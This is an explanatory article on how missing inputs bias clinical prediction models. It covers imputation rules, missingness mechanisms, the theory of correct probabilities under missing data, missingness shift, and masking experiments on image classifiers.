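# Missing-input bias in clinical prediction models: how absent features distort predictions, and how to correct them

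## How a clinical model comes to run with inputs missing

A clinical prediction model is a formula or trained classifier that uses a patient's measurements to estimate the probability that the patient has a condition now (a diagnostic model) or will develop some outcome later (a prognostic model). Doctors and nurses use the probability to help decide who gets a scan, a preventive drug or closer monitoring. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) gives two widely used examples: QRISK, which estimates a person's future risk of cardiovascular disease, and EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of death shortly after heart surgery.

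Most clinical prediction models need a value for every input. At the bedside, some values are often missing, so the software fills in substitutes. These substitutes can consistently push the predicted probability up or down. Missing-input bias is the systematic difference between a model's output when inputs are missing and the correct probability given what is known about the patient.

### From measurements to a decision

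Many clinical models are logistic regressions. The software multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to a constant. The resulting score is the logarithm of the odds, or logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). The software converts it to a probability with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). Neural networks that classify scans or text usually finish the same way, with one logit per class.

Take an invented model for death in hospital with two inputs, age and blood lactate (a substance whose level rises when tissues get too little blood):

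score = −3 + 1 (if the patient is over 70) + 0.5 × lactate in mmol/L

A 75-year-old with a lactate of 4 scores 0, which corresponds to a probability of 50%. With a lactate of 1, the same patient scores −1.5, or 18%.

Predicted risks like these can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed risk, so about 18 in 100 of the patients given a risk of 18% should die. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients, usually measured by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Combining Missing Data Imputation and Internal Validation in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Mi, Tendulkar and colleagues, 2025) explains that the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome got a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not. *Developing clinical prediction models* (Efthimiou,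 Seo and colleagues, 2024) stresses that a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In the invented model, adding 1 to every patient's score leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but moves the patient at 18% to 38%. Adding 1 only to the patients whose lactate is missing, which is roughly what a bad fill-in rule does, also worsens the ranking, because patients with no lactate value move past patients who have one.

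The decision threshold is the probability at which staff act. If a ward calls the intensive care team at 20%, the difference between 18% and 27% matters a great deal, while the difference between 40% and 60% hardly matters. Setting the threshold is a clinical choice. *Admission photoplethysmography-based mortality prediction in hospitalized Ugandan children* uses a threshold chosen to catch at least 80% of the high-risk children.

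### Why the value is not there

Often an input is missing because nobody ordered the test. Doctors request blood lactate when they suspect sepsis or failing circulation, and *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (Delord, 2026) found a first-day lactate in only 50.6% of 11,362 stays in an older public set of intensive care records. In other cases the result isn't ready yet. Hospitals routinely draw blood in the early morning so that results are ready for the ward round three or four hours later, according to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*. A model that runs in between won't have those results. Sometimes staff order the test but the result never reaches the record.

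Inputs can also be missing because of problems with equipment or data entry. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) describes a model for nausea and vomiting after surgery that was used at a Dutch university hospital. The electronic record calculated the risk during anaesthesia, when the doctor could no longer ask the patient about smoking or past sickness. The type of operation was commonly missing too, because staff had typed it as free text that the model could not use. The paper also mentions devices that are unavailable when needed. More generally, it notes that researchers may build a model on a carefully collected cohort, and ordinary staff then use it on lower-quality records.

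Inputs can also be missing because some patients decline to answer questions and others are unable to. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) gives the example of an unconscious person brought in after a crash, who cannot report a clotting disorder.

Some hospitals never collect an input the model needs. Efthimiou and colleagues cite a review of prognostic models for multiple sclerosis in which 44 of 75 models used inputs that primary care or a standard hospital was unlikely to measure. Most patient records would be incomplete for these models from the first day of use.

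How often inputs are missing depends heavily on the setting. Among 678 adults taken to a Bordeaux trauma centre after high-velocity accidents, Catoire and colleagues found at least one of four inputs missing in 37.5%. In *Development and validation of a postpartum cardiovascular disease risk prediction model*, Wambua, Crowe and colleagues (2025) tested QRISK3, the current version of QRISK, on the general-practice records of 567,667 women who had been pregnant. Blood pressure was missing for 16%, body mass index for 24%, and the cholesterol ratio for 91%.

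### Three mechanisms, and a separate question

Statisticians sort gaps by what makes them more or less likely. Write M = 1 when an input is missing and M = 0 when it is present. The standard scheme, which builds on Donald Rubin's work from 1976, has three classes:

- *Missing completely at random*: the probability that M = 1 depends on nothing about the patient. A laboratory analyser breaks down and every sample from that shift goes to waste.
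- *Missing at random*: the probability depends only on values that are on record. A ward protocol calls for a lactate whenever the recorded heart rate passes a set limit. Among patients with the same recorded heart rate, those with and without a lactate result would have had similar lactates.
- *Missing not at random*: the probability depends on the missing value itself, or on something unrecorded that goes along with it. A doctor notices cold, mottled skin, writes nothing down and orders a lactate. The patients who looked well, and got no test, would mostly have had lower values.

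The second name is unfortunate, since a gap that follows a protocol is hardly random in the everyday sense. Whether the label applies also depends on which recorded variables the analyst takes into account. In Delord's intensive care data, the decision to measure lactate was associated with the inputs of a basic mortality model, such as age, heart rate and level of consciousness. Among patients alike on those inputs, it was also associated with mechanical ventilation and arterial blood sampling, which were recorded but not included in the model. "At random" is therefore implausible given the model's inputs alone, but might be plausible if the analyst also accounts for ventilation and blood sampling. No one can check this directly, because the untested patients have no lactate values.

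Informative missingness means that the absence of a measurement helps predict the patient's outcome, even when the values that are present are taken into account. In Delord's data, 18.4% of the patients with a lactate result died in hospital, against 10.3% of those without one. The basic inputs account for only part of that difference. When Delord fitted a model with those inputs to the tested patients and applied it to the untested ones, it predicted 12.3% deaths where 10.3% occurred. The timing of a test can also be informative. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* reports that the hour at which staff order a laboratory test predicts death, in some cases more strongly than the result does.

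Although a missing lactate result is mildly reassuring, a missing drug history can be a bad sign. Catoire and colleagues describe a model that predicts traumatic brain injury partly from anticoagulant use, in a setting where patients who cannot name their medicines are more likely to have the injury. Their example also shows why informative missingness needs its own name. If injury alone determined who could answer, and the development data recorded every patient's eventual diagnosis, the drug history would count as missing at random, because its absence would depend only on recorded data. That absence would still be highly informative to a doctor who does not yet have the diagnosis.

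It is easy to guess wrong about which patients will be missing a measurement. In the Bordeaux records, pulse oximetry, the fingertip reading of blood oxygen, was missing for 32.7% of the severely injured and 13.7% of the rest. Catoire and colleagues had expected that staff might instead skip it in patients who did not look badly hurt.

A blank field does not show why the value is missing. Gao, Albu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records*, separate measurements that staff judged unnecessary from those missing for unknown reasons, such as a result lost between laboratory and record. They note that telling the two apart may require searching clinical notes and ordering systems. The mix of reasons can also change. If a hospital makes pulse oximetry routine, a missing reading no longer means what it did in the data used to develop the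 model. A change between development and deployment in the pattern of missing inputs, or in the reasons they are missing, is called a missingness shift.

### What the software puts in the gap

The crudest rule is to replace a missing input with zero. In the invented model, a 75-year-old with no lactate result then scores −2, or 12%, because the model uses a lactate of zero, which no living patient has. If the developers have rescaled the inputs so that each averages zero, filling in zero is the same as filling in the average. A real example is QRISK3, a very widely used tool that takes the variability of blood pressure as one of its inputs. Its online demonstrator, run by QRISK, invites users to leave this and several other fields blank if they do not know the value. Primary Care IT, a firm that builds the calculator into general-practice software, says on its help page *QRISK3 Calculation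 in EMIS* that a blank there amounts to a variability of zero, and always gives a lower score than the firm's own estimate of the variability would. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* gives a conflicting account, in which the calculator fills the field with an average for the patient's age, sex and ethnicity.

Another common rule is to assume that a risk factor is absent if it isn't recorded. Wambua and colleagues, following how QRISK3 works in practice, counted a woman with no diabetes entry as not diabetic, one with no smoking entry as a non-smoker, and one with no ethnicity entry as white. For the invented patient, the equivalent is to assume a healthy lactate of about 1, which gives a prediction of 18%.

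Software can also insert the average, either of everyone or of people of the same age and sex. If the average lactate is 2, the patient's score is −1, which gives a predicted risk of 27%. The same patient's predicted risk can therefore be 12%, 18% or 27%, depending on how the software is programmed to handle the empty field, and only 27% is above the 20% threshold for calling intensive care.

Models built from decision trees can run without a substitute for a missing value. A tree sorts patients through a series of splits ("is lactate above 2?"), and programs such as XGBoost send a patient with no lactate value down a default branch set during training. A related approach treats "missing" as one more value the input can take.

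Images and text need other methods, because a pixel can't be removed from an image without something taking its place. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual workaround, blacking the pixels out, and warns that this may itself introduce bias. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) covered parts of medical images with black patches, replaced words in medical exam questions with the placeholder UNKWORDS, and replaced values in tables with averages. In such studies the inputs are usually available, and researchers remove them on purpose, a procedure called ablation, to find out which ones a prediction depends on.

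Four more elaborate methods recur throughout the literature:

- *Regression imputation* predicts the missing value from the patient's other inputs and inserts that single prediction. Kappen and colleagues did something of this kind when they used the surgical department, such as gynaecology, to estimate whether an operation was of a high-risk type.
- *Multiple imputation* draws several plausible values instead of one, and so produces several completed datasets whose results the analyst then combines. In its standard form it needs the development data to hand at the moment of prediction.
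- A *missing indicator* is an extra input, M itself, that lets the model give a weight to the fact of absence.
- *Pattern submodels* are separate models for each missingness pattern, that is, each list of absent inputs, and every one uses only the inputs that are present. Two inputs call for four models and ten call for 1,024.

### A shifted output and a wrong one

Two different quantities go by nearly the same name. Machine-learning papers mostly use "missingness bias" for a change in the model's own behaviour. Sridhar and colleagues, following Jain and colleagues, count how often a model predicts each class on complete inputs, count again after ablation, and compute the distance between the two sets of frequencies:

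D_KL( class frequencies on ablated inputs ‖ class frequencies on complete inputs )

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets match and grows as they become more different. The quantity could more plainly be called class-frequency shift. The formula does not include the patients' true outcomes, whereas measuring missing-input bias means comparing the model's output with the correct probability given what is known. Whether "what is known" includes the fact that a test is missing is a separate theoretical question.

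A missing input can greatly shift the predicted class frequencies even when the model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated. Imagine 100 patients, 30 of whom have a disease, and a blood test that shows exactly which ones. With the test result, a good model predicts "ill" for 30 patients and "well" for 70. Without it, if nothing else distinguishes the patients, the correct probability of disease is 30% for each of them. Software that predicts the more likely class will then label all 100 "well". The class frequencies have gone from 30/70 to 0/100, a divergence of about 0.36.

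Conversely, the shift can be zero even when the predictions are poor. Suppose that without the blood test the model relies on the bed number and gives 30 arbitrary patients a 99% probability of disease. The class frequencies are again 30/70, so the shift is zero, even though only about nine of those 30 patients are ill.

The shift in a prediction when an input is removed can still be a useful measurement. Sridhar and colleagues show a brain scan that a model classed as "tumor". When they blacked out parts of the image away from the tumour, the prediction changed to "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible. If the hidden parts carried no information about the diagnosis, the probability should not have changed, so the shift is good evidence of error. A shift is weaker evidence of error when doctors rely on the removed input, because a sensible probability should change when that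 input is missing.

Ablation also removes values for different reasons than those that cause real gaps. The formula assumes that researchers blank each input independently with a fixed probability, so the values are missing completely at random. Whether a lactate is hidden is therefore unrelated to the patient's condition. In Delord's records, however, patients for whom no doctor thought a lactate worth ordering died at a little over half the rate of those who had one measured.

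## Theory: what the correct prediction is when an input is missing

Take a model with a single input, a test T that comes back positive (T = 1) or negative (T = 0):

logit = −3 + 4T

A positive result gives a logit of 1, which is a 73.1% probability of disease. A negative result gives a logit of −3, or 4.7%. In this example, both probabilities are correct, 30% of the clinic's patients would test positive, and staff send anyone with a risk above 20% for a scan. A patient arrives whose result is missing. We first consider results that are missing purely by accident, such as when a sample tube is dropped, so that patients without a result are just like everyone else.

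### Averaging the predictions

The patient's result would have been either positive or negative, and the model has a prediction for each. The correct probability weights the two predictions by how likely each result was:

0.30 × 73.11% + 0.70 × 4.74% = 25.3%

Of 1,000 patients whose samples were lost this way, about 253 would have the disease. The patient's risk is therefore above the 20% threshold, and they should have the scan.

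The same reasoning works for any model and any set of missing inputs. Write Y = 1 for a patient who has the disease, x_obs for the values on record and x_mis for the missing ones. Then

P(Y = 1 | x_obs) = Σ P(Y = 1 | x_obs, x_mis) × P(x_mis | x_obs)

where the sum runs over every value the missing inputs could take (for a continuous input such as lactate, it becomes an integral). Khosravi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *What to Expect of Classifiers?*, call the result the expected prediction.

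The formula requires the model's prediction for each complete set of inputs and the distribution of the missing inputs among patients with the same recorded values. The model supplies only the predictions, so it is not enough to determine the correct answer for a patient with missing inputs. Khosravi and colleagues demonstrate this with a logistic regression that has two yes/no inputs. They construct two populations in which the model is exactly right for everyone with complete data. For a person with both inputs missing, the correct probability is 50% in one population and 36% in the other.

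Exact averaging also takes much more computation as more inputs go missing. One missing yes/no input requires two predictions, and twenty require more than a million. Khosravi and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard (no known method solves every case efficiently) even for a logistic regression whose inputs are independent of each other within each outcome group. The usual workaround is to draw a manageable number of plausible values at random and average the resulting predictions.

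### Where the errors come from

Most software fills in a single value instead of averaging over the possible ones. If it fills in zero, it treats the patient as having tested negative and outputs 4.7%. Zero is a poor guess, since 30% of such patients would have tested positive. Filling in the average, T = 0.3, gives a logit of −1.8 and a probability of 14.2%, which is closer to 25.3% but still well below it. If the threshold for a scan is 20%, the patient doesn't get one under either rule.

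The remaining 11 points arise because software that fills in the mean averages the input and then converts it to a probability, when it should convert first and average afterwards. The order matters because the curve that turns a logit into a probability (the inverse link function) isn't straight. A positive test adds 68 points to the patient's risk, so a 30% chance of a positive test should add about 20. Filling in the mean instead moves the logit 30% of the way from its value for a negative test to its value for a positive one, which adds only 9 points because the curve is nearly flat around a logit of −3.

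Khosravi and colleagues derive the direction of this error from Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of curved functions. Filling in the mean makes the prediction too low if every plausible value of the missing input would keep the probability below 50%, and too high if every plausible value would keep it above 50%. A model for an uncommon outcome mostly predicts probabilities below 50%, so mean filling will tend to make it underestimate patients' risk.

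*What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues, 2021) shows that the error is at most half the curvature of the prediction function multiplied by the variance left in the missing input after accounting for the recorded values. For the test T, that limit is about 16 percentage points, and the actual error is 11. For the invented lactate model of the previous section, the limit for a 75-year-old is only 1.2 points if lactate has a roughly bell-shaped distribution with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The correct probability is about 28%, and filling in the mean gives 27%. So the curve matters a great deal only when the missing test has a large weight and an unpredictable result.

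A better fill value reduces the error but seldom removes it. Josse, Prost and colleagues (2019), in *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values*, give an example in which two inputs are always equal. Filling in one from the other then gives the correct prediction, because there is no uncertainty to average over. If the two differ by random noise, a single fill value gives the wrong prediction unless the prediction function is linear.

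There is another way to go wrong, which is to ignore why the value is missing. Suppose the clinic's staff test only half of their patients, and choose the ones who look ill. Half of the tested patients are positive, but only 10% of the untested ones would have been, which still makes 30% overall. The correct probability for an untested patient is now

0.10 × 73.11% + 0.90 × 4.74% = 11.6%

and there is no need for a scan. Nothing about the test or the disease has changed. The weights in the average have changed, because they now have to describe untested patients and not patients in general.

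Data from the tested patients alone can't determine those weights. *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation* (2026) notes that imputation models learn from records where the value is present, then fill in records where it is absent. When values are missing at random, the ideal imputation is the same for both groups. When they are not, as in this clinic, predicting them also requires knowing how the gaps arise (*Marformer*, 2026). Here, staff don't test one in six of the patients who would have been positive and 64% of those who would have been negative. With these two rates, Bayes' rule gives the 10%, but in a real clinic nobody knows them.

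Missingness can also be related to the outcome directly, not only through the missing value. Josse and colleagues construct a case where an input X is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a coin toss decides whether it is missing, and the outcome averages X when the input is present but 3X when it is missing. If the missing X is filled in with its average of 0.5, a model trained on complete records predicts 0.5, but the correct prediction is 1.5. Using another value between 0 and 1, or a set of plausible draws, doesn't correct this, because X has the same distribution in both groups and only its relationship to the outcome differs. The trauma patient who can't name any medicines because of a brain injury is a clinical example.

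### Two targets

For an untested patient in the selective clinic, there are now two candidates for the correct probability, 25.3% and 11.6%. Both are true statements about groups of patients. Catoire and colleagues give them names:

- The *missingness-unconditional* probability, P(Y | x_obs), uses only the values that are on record. It is 25.3%, the frequency of disease among all patients with those recorded values, whether or not anyone tested them.
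- The *missingness-conditional* probability, P(Y | x_obs, M), also uses the fact that the other values are missing. It is 11.6%, the frequency of disease among patients with the same recorded values and the same gaps.

The size of a model's missing-input bias therefore depends on the target used to measure it. For this patient, an output of 25.3% matches the unconditional target exactly but is nearly 14 percentage points above the conditional target.

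The two targets are the same when, among patients with the same recorded values, knowing which values are missing doesn't further help predict the outcome. This condition holds when values are missing because sample tubes were dropped, but not when they are missing because of selective testing. Values missing completely at random always meet it, but values missing at random may not, as with the trauma patients' drug histories. The targets can differ even for a patient with no missing values. In the trauma example, being able to name one's medicines is itself a sign that the brain is uninjured.

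When the targets differ, the conditional probability gives more accurate predictions because it uses the missingness pattern as well as everything the unconditional probability uses. It is also easier to learn, because every patient in the development data has a pattern and developers can measure how often the outcome occurred among patients with the same one. In the clinic, 11.6% of untested patients had the disease, and developers can calculate this without knowing why staff skipped the test or what it would have found. This works under any missingness mechanism, provided the outcomes are known and there are enough patients with each pattern.

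The unconditional probability is harder to estimate. For a patient with no result, it is the frequency of disease in the whole clinic, which is easy to calculate in this small example. But for a patient who tested positive, it is the frequency of disease among everyone who would test positive, including people whom staff never tested, and the records don't show which of the untested people would have tested positive.

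Suppose the clinic has 1,000 patients. Staff tested 500, of whom 250 were positive, and 73.1% of those 250 had the disease. Among the 500 untested patients, 58 had the disease. One explanation for the 58 is that 50 untested patients would have tested positive, with the same 73.1% risk. Another is that 125 would have tested positive, but with a risk of only 32.1%, perhaps because a positive result in someone who looks well is more often a false alarm. Both explanations fit the records, and data on more patients of the same kind would not show which is right. The unconditional probability of disease after a positive test is 73.1% under the first explanation and 59.4% under the second. The conditional probability is 73.1% under both, because it covers only patients whom staff chose to test.

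When several inputs are each sometimes missing, the same problem also affects most patients with incomplete data, because the values they do have are missing for others. Developers then need to assume either that values are missing at random or that a somewhat weaker condition identified by Catoire and colleagues holds; either is enough. Under the weaker condition, among patients with known outcomes, whether a value is missing may depend on the recorded values and the outcome, but not on the missing values themselves. In both cases, multiple imputation with well-chosen models recovers the unconditional probability.

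This explains why pattern submodels and other methods that break the textbook rules for statistical inference can give excellent predictions even when data are not missing at random. According to Catoire and colleagues, inference and prediction have different goals. The missing-at-random condition protects estimates of how the inputs relate to the outcome across all patients, and a prediction for a patient with a given pattern of missing inputs doesn't need those estimates.

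### When the reasons for the gaps change

Now suppose the clinic's analyser breaks and nobody gets tested for a week. The untested group now includes every patient, not just those who looked well, and 30% of them would have tested positive. The correct conditional probability for each is back at 25.3%, the same as the unconditional probability, which the breakdown did not change. A model that learned from the old records still predicts 11.6%, less than half the true risk, so no one gets a scan.

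Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, define this kind of change as one where the joint distribution of the true inputs and the outcome, P(X, Y), stays the same between development and deployment, but the mechanism that decides which inputs are missing changes. Their motivating case is a regional healthcare provider whose records marked only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated, while public health data put the figure for the region's adults between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people had probably been vaccinated at a pharmacy or a stadium, and the provider had no record of it. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would rise suddenly without any change in the patients.

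*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) describes the same problem in clinical terms. When staff change how they observe patients, both the recorded values and their relation to the outcome change, even though the underlying biology is constant. Developers can cause such a change themselves. Catoire and colleagues warn that when researchers take special care to measure everything in a study, the development data will have fewer and different gaps than the clinic's data. A successful model can also cause a change, because practitioners who learn from a study which variables matter may start to measure them systematically, as Josse and colleagues point out.

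The conditional target can stay correct when missingness shifts. Zhou and colleagues prove that the best predictor is the same before and after the shift if the record marks which values are missing and the gaps are either completely random or depend only on inputs that are always present. In these cases the missingness pattern adds no information about the outcome, so the two targets coincide. A fitted model may still do worse than the best predictor. *Prediction with Incomplete Data under Agnostic Mask Distribution Shift* (2023) warns that training can make a model depend on which gaps occur together, or on which values accompany them, and those patterns may not last.

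The guarantee disappears if the record doesn't mark the gaps. In the vaccination data, a zero could mean "not vaccinated" or "nobody told us". Zhou and colleagues show that a change in the rate of such hidden gaps alters the best predictor even when the gaps are completely random, and that the old predictor can then do worse than ignoring the inputs altogether. In one version of their example, an outcome depends on two inputs that nearly cancel each other out:

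Y = 3X₁ + X₂ + noise, where X₂ = −3X₁ + other variation

A linear model with weights of 3 on X₁ and 1 on X₂ is ideal when both inputs are present. If X₁ is missing and software replaces it with zero, the prediction depends on X₂ alone, and nothing offsets the part of X₂ that comes from X₁. If every source of variation has a variance of 1, the model's average squared error is 10, compared with 2 for predicting the average outcome for every patient. Larger weights can make this gap arbitrarily large.

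The choice of target depends partly on how stable the developer expects the clinic's testing habits to be. The unconditional target is safe when the analyser breaks, but using it in an ordinary week means scanning every untested patient, although only 11.6% of them have the disease. The conditional target avoids those scans but fails when the analyser breaks. Catoire and colleagues don't favour either target. They ask developers to state the target before building the model, and to weigh how informative the missing values are against the risk that this will change. Records that distinguished "not ordered" from "analyser down" would make the choice easier, although the development data would need enough patients of both kinds.

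### What the imputation theorems do and don't cover

Two well-known theorems about filling in missing values do not cover the common situation in which a model already trained on complete records receives a single filled-in value. Both theorems are correct, but they can be misread as proof that filling in missing values is harmless.

Josse and colleagues start from a perfect model for complete data. At prediction time, they use multiple imputation, which repeatedly draws the missing inputs from their distribution given the recorded ones, and they average the model's outputs. They prove that the result is the best possible prediction for every missingness pattern, provided that missingness depends only on inputs that are always present. *Integrated Imputation-Classification for Supervised Learning with Missing Data* (2026) includes a similar proof for classifiers. The procedure carries out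 the averaging formula by random sampling, so it works for a model trained only on complete data, but it has to average predictions over many draws. With a single random draw for test T, 30% of patients would get a risk of 73.1% and the rest 4.7%, which is correct on average, but chance would decide which risk each patient got.

Averaging over draws also requires the right distribution to draw from. If the software estimates it from the tested patients in the selective clinic, it will draw a positive result half the time and predict a risk of 38.9%, more than three times the correct 11.6%. Filling in the tested patients' average of 0.5 gives 26.9%, which is closer only because two errors partly cancel. The fill value is too high, which raises the prediction, but applying the curve to an average result instead of averaging the predictions lowers it. The table gives the risk for an untested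 patient under each rule, with the original model unchanged.

| Rule for the missing test | Gaps are accidents | Staff test selectively |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in zero | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Fill in the average of tested patients | 14.2% | 26.9% |
| Average predictions over draws based on tested patients | 25.3% | 38.9% |
| Correct conditional probability | 25.3% | 11.6% |

Le Morvan and colleagues proved a theorem about a different procedure, in which developers fill the gaps in the development data by a fixed rule, train a new model on the filled-in data, and use the same rule at deployment. If the learning method can approximate any function and has unlimited data, the resulting predictions are the best possible for almost any smooth rule, even a crude one, and under any missingness mechanism.

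Each patient can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per input. If there are three continuous inputs, patients with complete data are spread through three dimensions. When one input is missing, the filling rule computes it from the other two, so patients missing only that input all lie on a surface. Patients missing the same two inputs lie on a curve, and those missing all three lie on a single point. Different patterns almost never share the same surface, so a flexible learner can tell from a patient's position which inputs were missing and apply a separate rule to each pattern. In effect, it learns the conditional probability, using the fill value as a code for "missing".

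Bertsimas, Delarue and Pauphilet (2021), in *Beyond Impute-Then-Regress*, prove that for a single missing input, filling in a value and retraining gives the correct prediction only if filled-in values can always be distinguished from real ones. This means that α, the probability that a value equal to the fill was originally missing, must be 1. That is not a problem for a continuous input such as lactate, since hardly any patient has exactly the average value, but it is for a yes/no test. In the selective clinic, filling in zero combines the 50% of patients who had no test with the 25% who tested negative, so α is two thirds. The retrained model predicts 9.3% for all of them, which is too high for those who tested negative (4.7%) and too low for the untested (11.6%). Adding a separate category for "not tested" solves the problem.

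On public datasets with simulated outcomes, Bertsimas and colleagues found that replacing missing values with the most common category gave lower accuracy than treating them as a separate category. With the datasets' real outcomes, they found no significant difference. They suggest that limited data and limited models may matter more than the theorem in that case.

The retraining is essential because a model trained only on complete records has not learned that the fill value stands for a missing test. It treats T = 0.3 as a laboratory result three tenths of the way from negative to positive. Le Morvan and colleagues prove that applying the ideal complete-data model to filled-in records is not always optimal, even when each fill value is the true average given the recorded values and the missingness pattern. The remaining error is the curvature error described earlier. Some fill value does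 cancel it, such as T = 0.242 for the selective clinic, which gives 11.6%. But finding that value requires already knowing the correct answer or learning it from patients with missing tests and known outcomes.

Muller, Scornet and Josse (2026) note in *When Pattern-by-Pattern Works* that adding a missing indicator to a logistic regression and refitting it amounts to letting the data choose the fill constant. When T is the only input, this fully corrects the bias, because one constant is enough for all untested patients.

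### One logistic model for each pattern

A single constant is no longer enough once the model has other inputs. Suppose a score s that varies from patient to patient replaces the −3 in the model, and that T is missing by accident and unrelated to s. Averaging over T as before, the correct log-odds are −3.25 for a patient with s = −6, −1.09 for a patient with s = −3, and 0.60 for a patient with s = 0. In a logistic regression on s, each step of 3 in the score would change the log-odds by the same amount. Here the first step changes them by 2.16 and the second by 1.68, so no logistic regression on s can match the correct predictions for patients without the test.

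Reyero Lobo, Ayme and colleagues (2024) prove in *A primer on linear classification with missing data* that this result holds beyond the example. They assume that inputs are independent and have no upper or lower limit, and that values are missing completely at random. If a logistic model holds exactly for patients with complete data, it can't also hold exactly for patients with missing inputs, unless those inputs had no weight. Logistic pattern submodels are therefore slightly wrong even with unlimited data, and so is a logistic regression trained with a constant filled in for missing values.

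Muller and colleagues ask how wrong. They begin with the probit model, a close relative of logistic regression that uses the cumulative curve of the normal distribution to turn scores into probabilities. If the inputs follow a normal distribution within each missingness pattern, then averaging a probit curve over the missing inputs gives another probit curve, only flatter. Probit submodels are therefore exactly right. The logistic curve has nearly the same shape, so logistic submodels are nearly right, and the correct probability is close to

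σ( average score / √(1 + (π/8) × v) )

Here σ is the logistic function, the average score is the patient's expected logit given the recorded values and the pattern, and v is the variance that the missing inputs would have added to the score. A larger v increases the divisor and brings the result closer to 50%. The formula is still fairly accurate for the test T, even though T is far from normally distributed. With an average score of −1.8 and v = 3.36, it gives 23.5%, compared with the true value of 25.3% and the 14.2% obtained by filling in the mean.

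Under the theorem, the formula differs from the correct probability by at most about 3.6 percentage points (the paper's commentary gives 1.8, but the bound in the theorem is twice that). Each pattern of missing values can have its own averages and spreads, so the result covers some cases where values are missing not at random, including ones where staff test sicker patients. An error of that size would seldom matter much for a decision made at a risk of 20%, but it could for a preventive drug that doctors offer at 5%, and the theorem does not limit relative error. The result also depends on the assumption of a normal distribution. When Muller and colleagues gave the missing input a strongly skewed distribution, even the best logistic curve departed visibly from the true probabilities, and many laboratory values are skewed.

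These guarantees assume enough patients to fit a model for every pattern. In practice, most possible patterns never occur. In 18 of the 20 real datasets that Muller and colleagues examined, the ten most common patterns covered over 80% of the records. One dataset with 36 inputs contained only nine of the 68 billion possible patterns.

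## Masking experiments: measuring the shift and correcting a frozen model's outputs

Fitting a model to each pattern of missing inputs requires records from many patients with that pattern whose outcomes are known. Ablation, which means hiding inputs that are available, is easier because researchers know exactly what they hid and don't have to wait for outcomes. Most researchers who use ablation want to explain a model's predictions, not to prepare it for patients with missing tests, and this affects what they measure and what they count as a good result.

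### Blacking out parts of a photograph

LIME, a popular explanation method, hides random combinations of an image's regions, records how the prediction changes, and scores each region by how much the prediction depends on it. The scores only make sense if the substitute for a hidden region doesn't itself affect the prediction. In 2022 Jain and colleagues tested this assumption on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes such as "flatworm" and "carton". They compared two classifiers of similar size, ResNet-50 and ViT-S. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture and so needs a value for every pixel. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and works on the set of tokens.

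The researchers divided each photograph into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed more and more of them. For ResNet-50, they removed patches by blacking them out. The network classified a partly blacked-out photograph of a flatworm as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were missing. When half the patches were blacked out at random, its predictions across 10,000 test images were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Black squares make a photograph look a bit like a crossword, and the network evidently treated them as part of the picture.

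The test set has about the same number of photographs from each class, and hiding half of a photograph doesn't make it more likely to show a crossword. So this drift is an error, even though nobody calculated the correct probability for each masked image.

ResNet-50 also changed its individual predictions after losing a few patches, even when the researchers removed the least important ones first. Once they had hidden a quarter of the image, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to the old ones, as judged by distance in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. Filling the hidden regions with the average colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel gave results similar to those for black. Blurring the regions did less harm, but it left some of their content visible, and the researchers could often guess what a fully blurred photograph showed.

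The vision transformer can process any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens of the removed patches instead of filling them in. ViT-S's predictions then mostly stayed the same or changed to a similar class, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm, and they remained spread over the classes. Part of this advantage came from the architecture, because ViT-S also did much better than ResNet-50 when the patches were blacked out, though not as well as with the tokens dropped.

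Retraining also helped ResNet-50. After the researchers retrained both networks with half the patches of each image removed at random, ResNet-50 kept its predictions for much longer as patches were removed, while ViT-S behaved about as before. They point out that retraining takes a lot of computation (about 20 hours on four graphics processors for networks of this size) and produces a different network, so an explanation of the new one may not hold for the old one. The second objection matters to someone who has to explain a model already in use, but hardly matters to a hospital that just wants good predictions.

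Missing-input bias severely damaged explanations of ResNet-50's predictions. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours and compared the regions it marked as most important. For ResNet-50, the regions marked under any two colours agreed little more than random choices would have. They also tested whether hiding the regions LIME had marked changed the prediction faster than hiding random ones. It did for ViT-S but not for ResNet-50, because black patches anywhere changed ResNet-50's prediction.

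All of these measurements concern the predicted class. A network that still predicts "flatworm" with most of the image missing does well on them. It should also be less confident than it was with the full image, but these measurements don't show whether it is.

### MCal: a small layer on the outputs

Retraining a model or changing its architecture requires access to its internals. Sridhar and colleagues, in work presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, argue that neither is usually necessary. They had seen the prediction for one brain scan shift toward "healthy" while its tumour was still visible. The same shift appeared across their scans as a whole, and it persisted when they avoided masking the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be. Their method, MCal, keeps the model's weights frozen and fits a correction to its logits.

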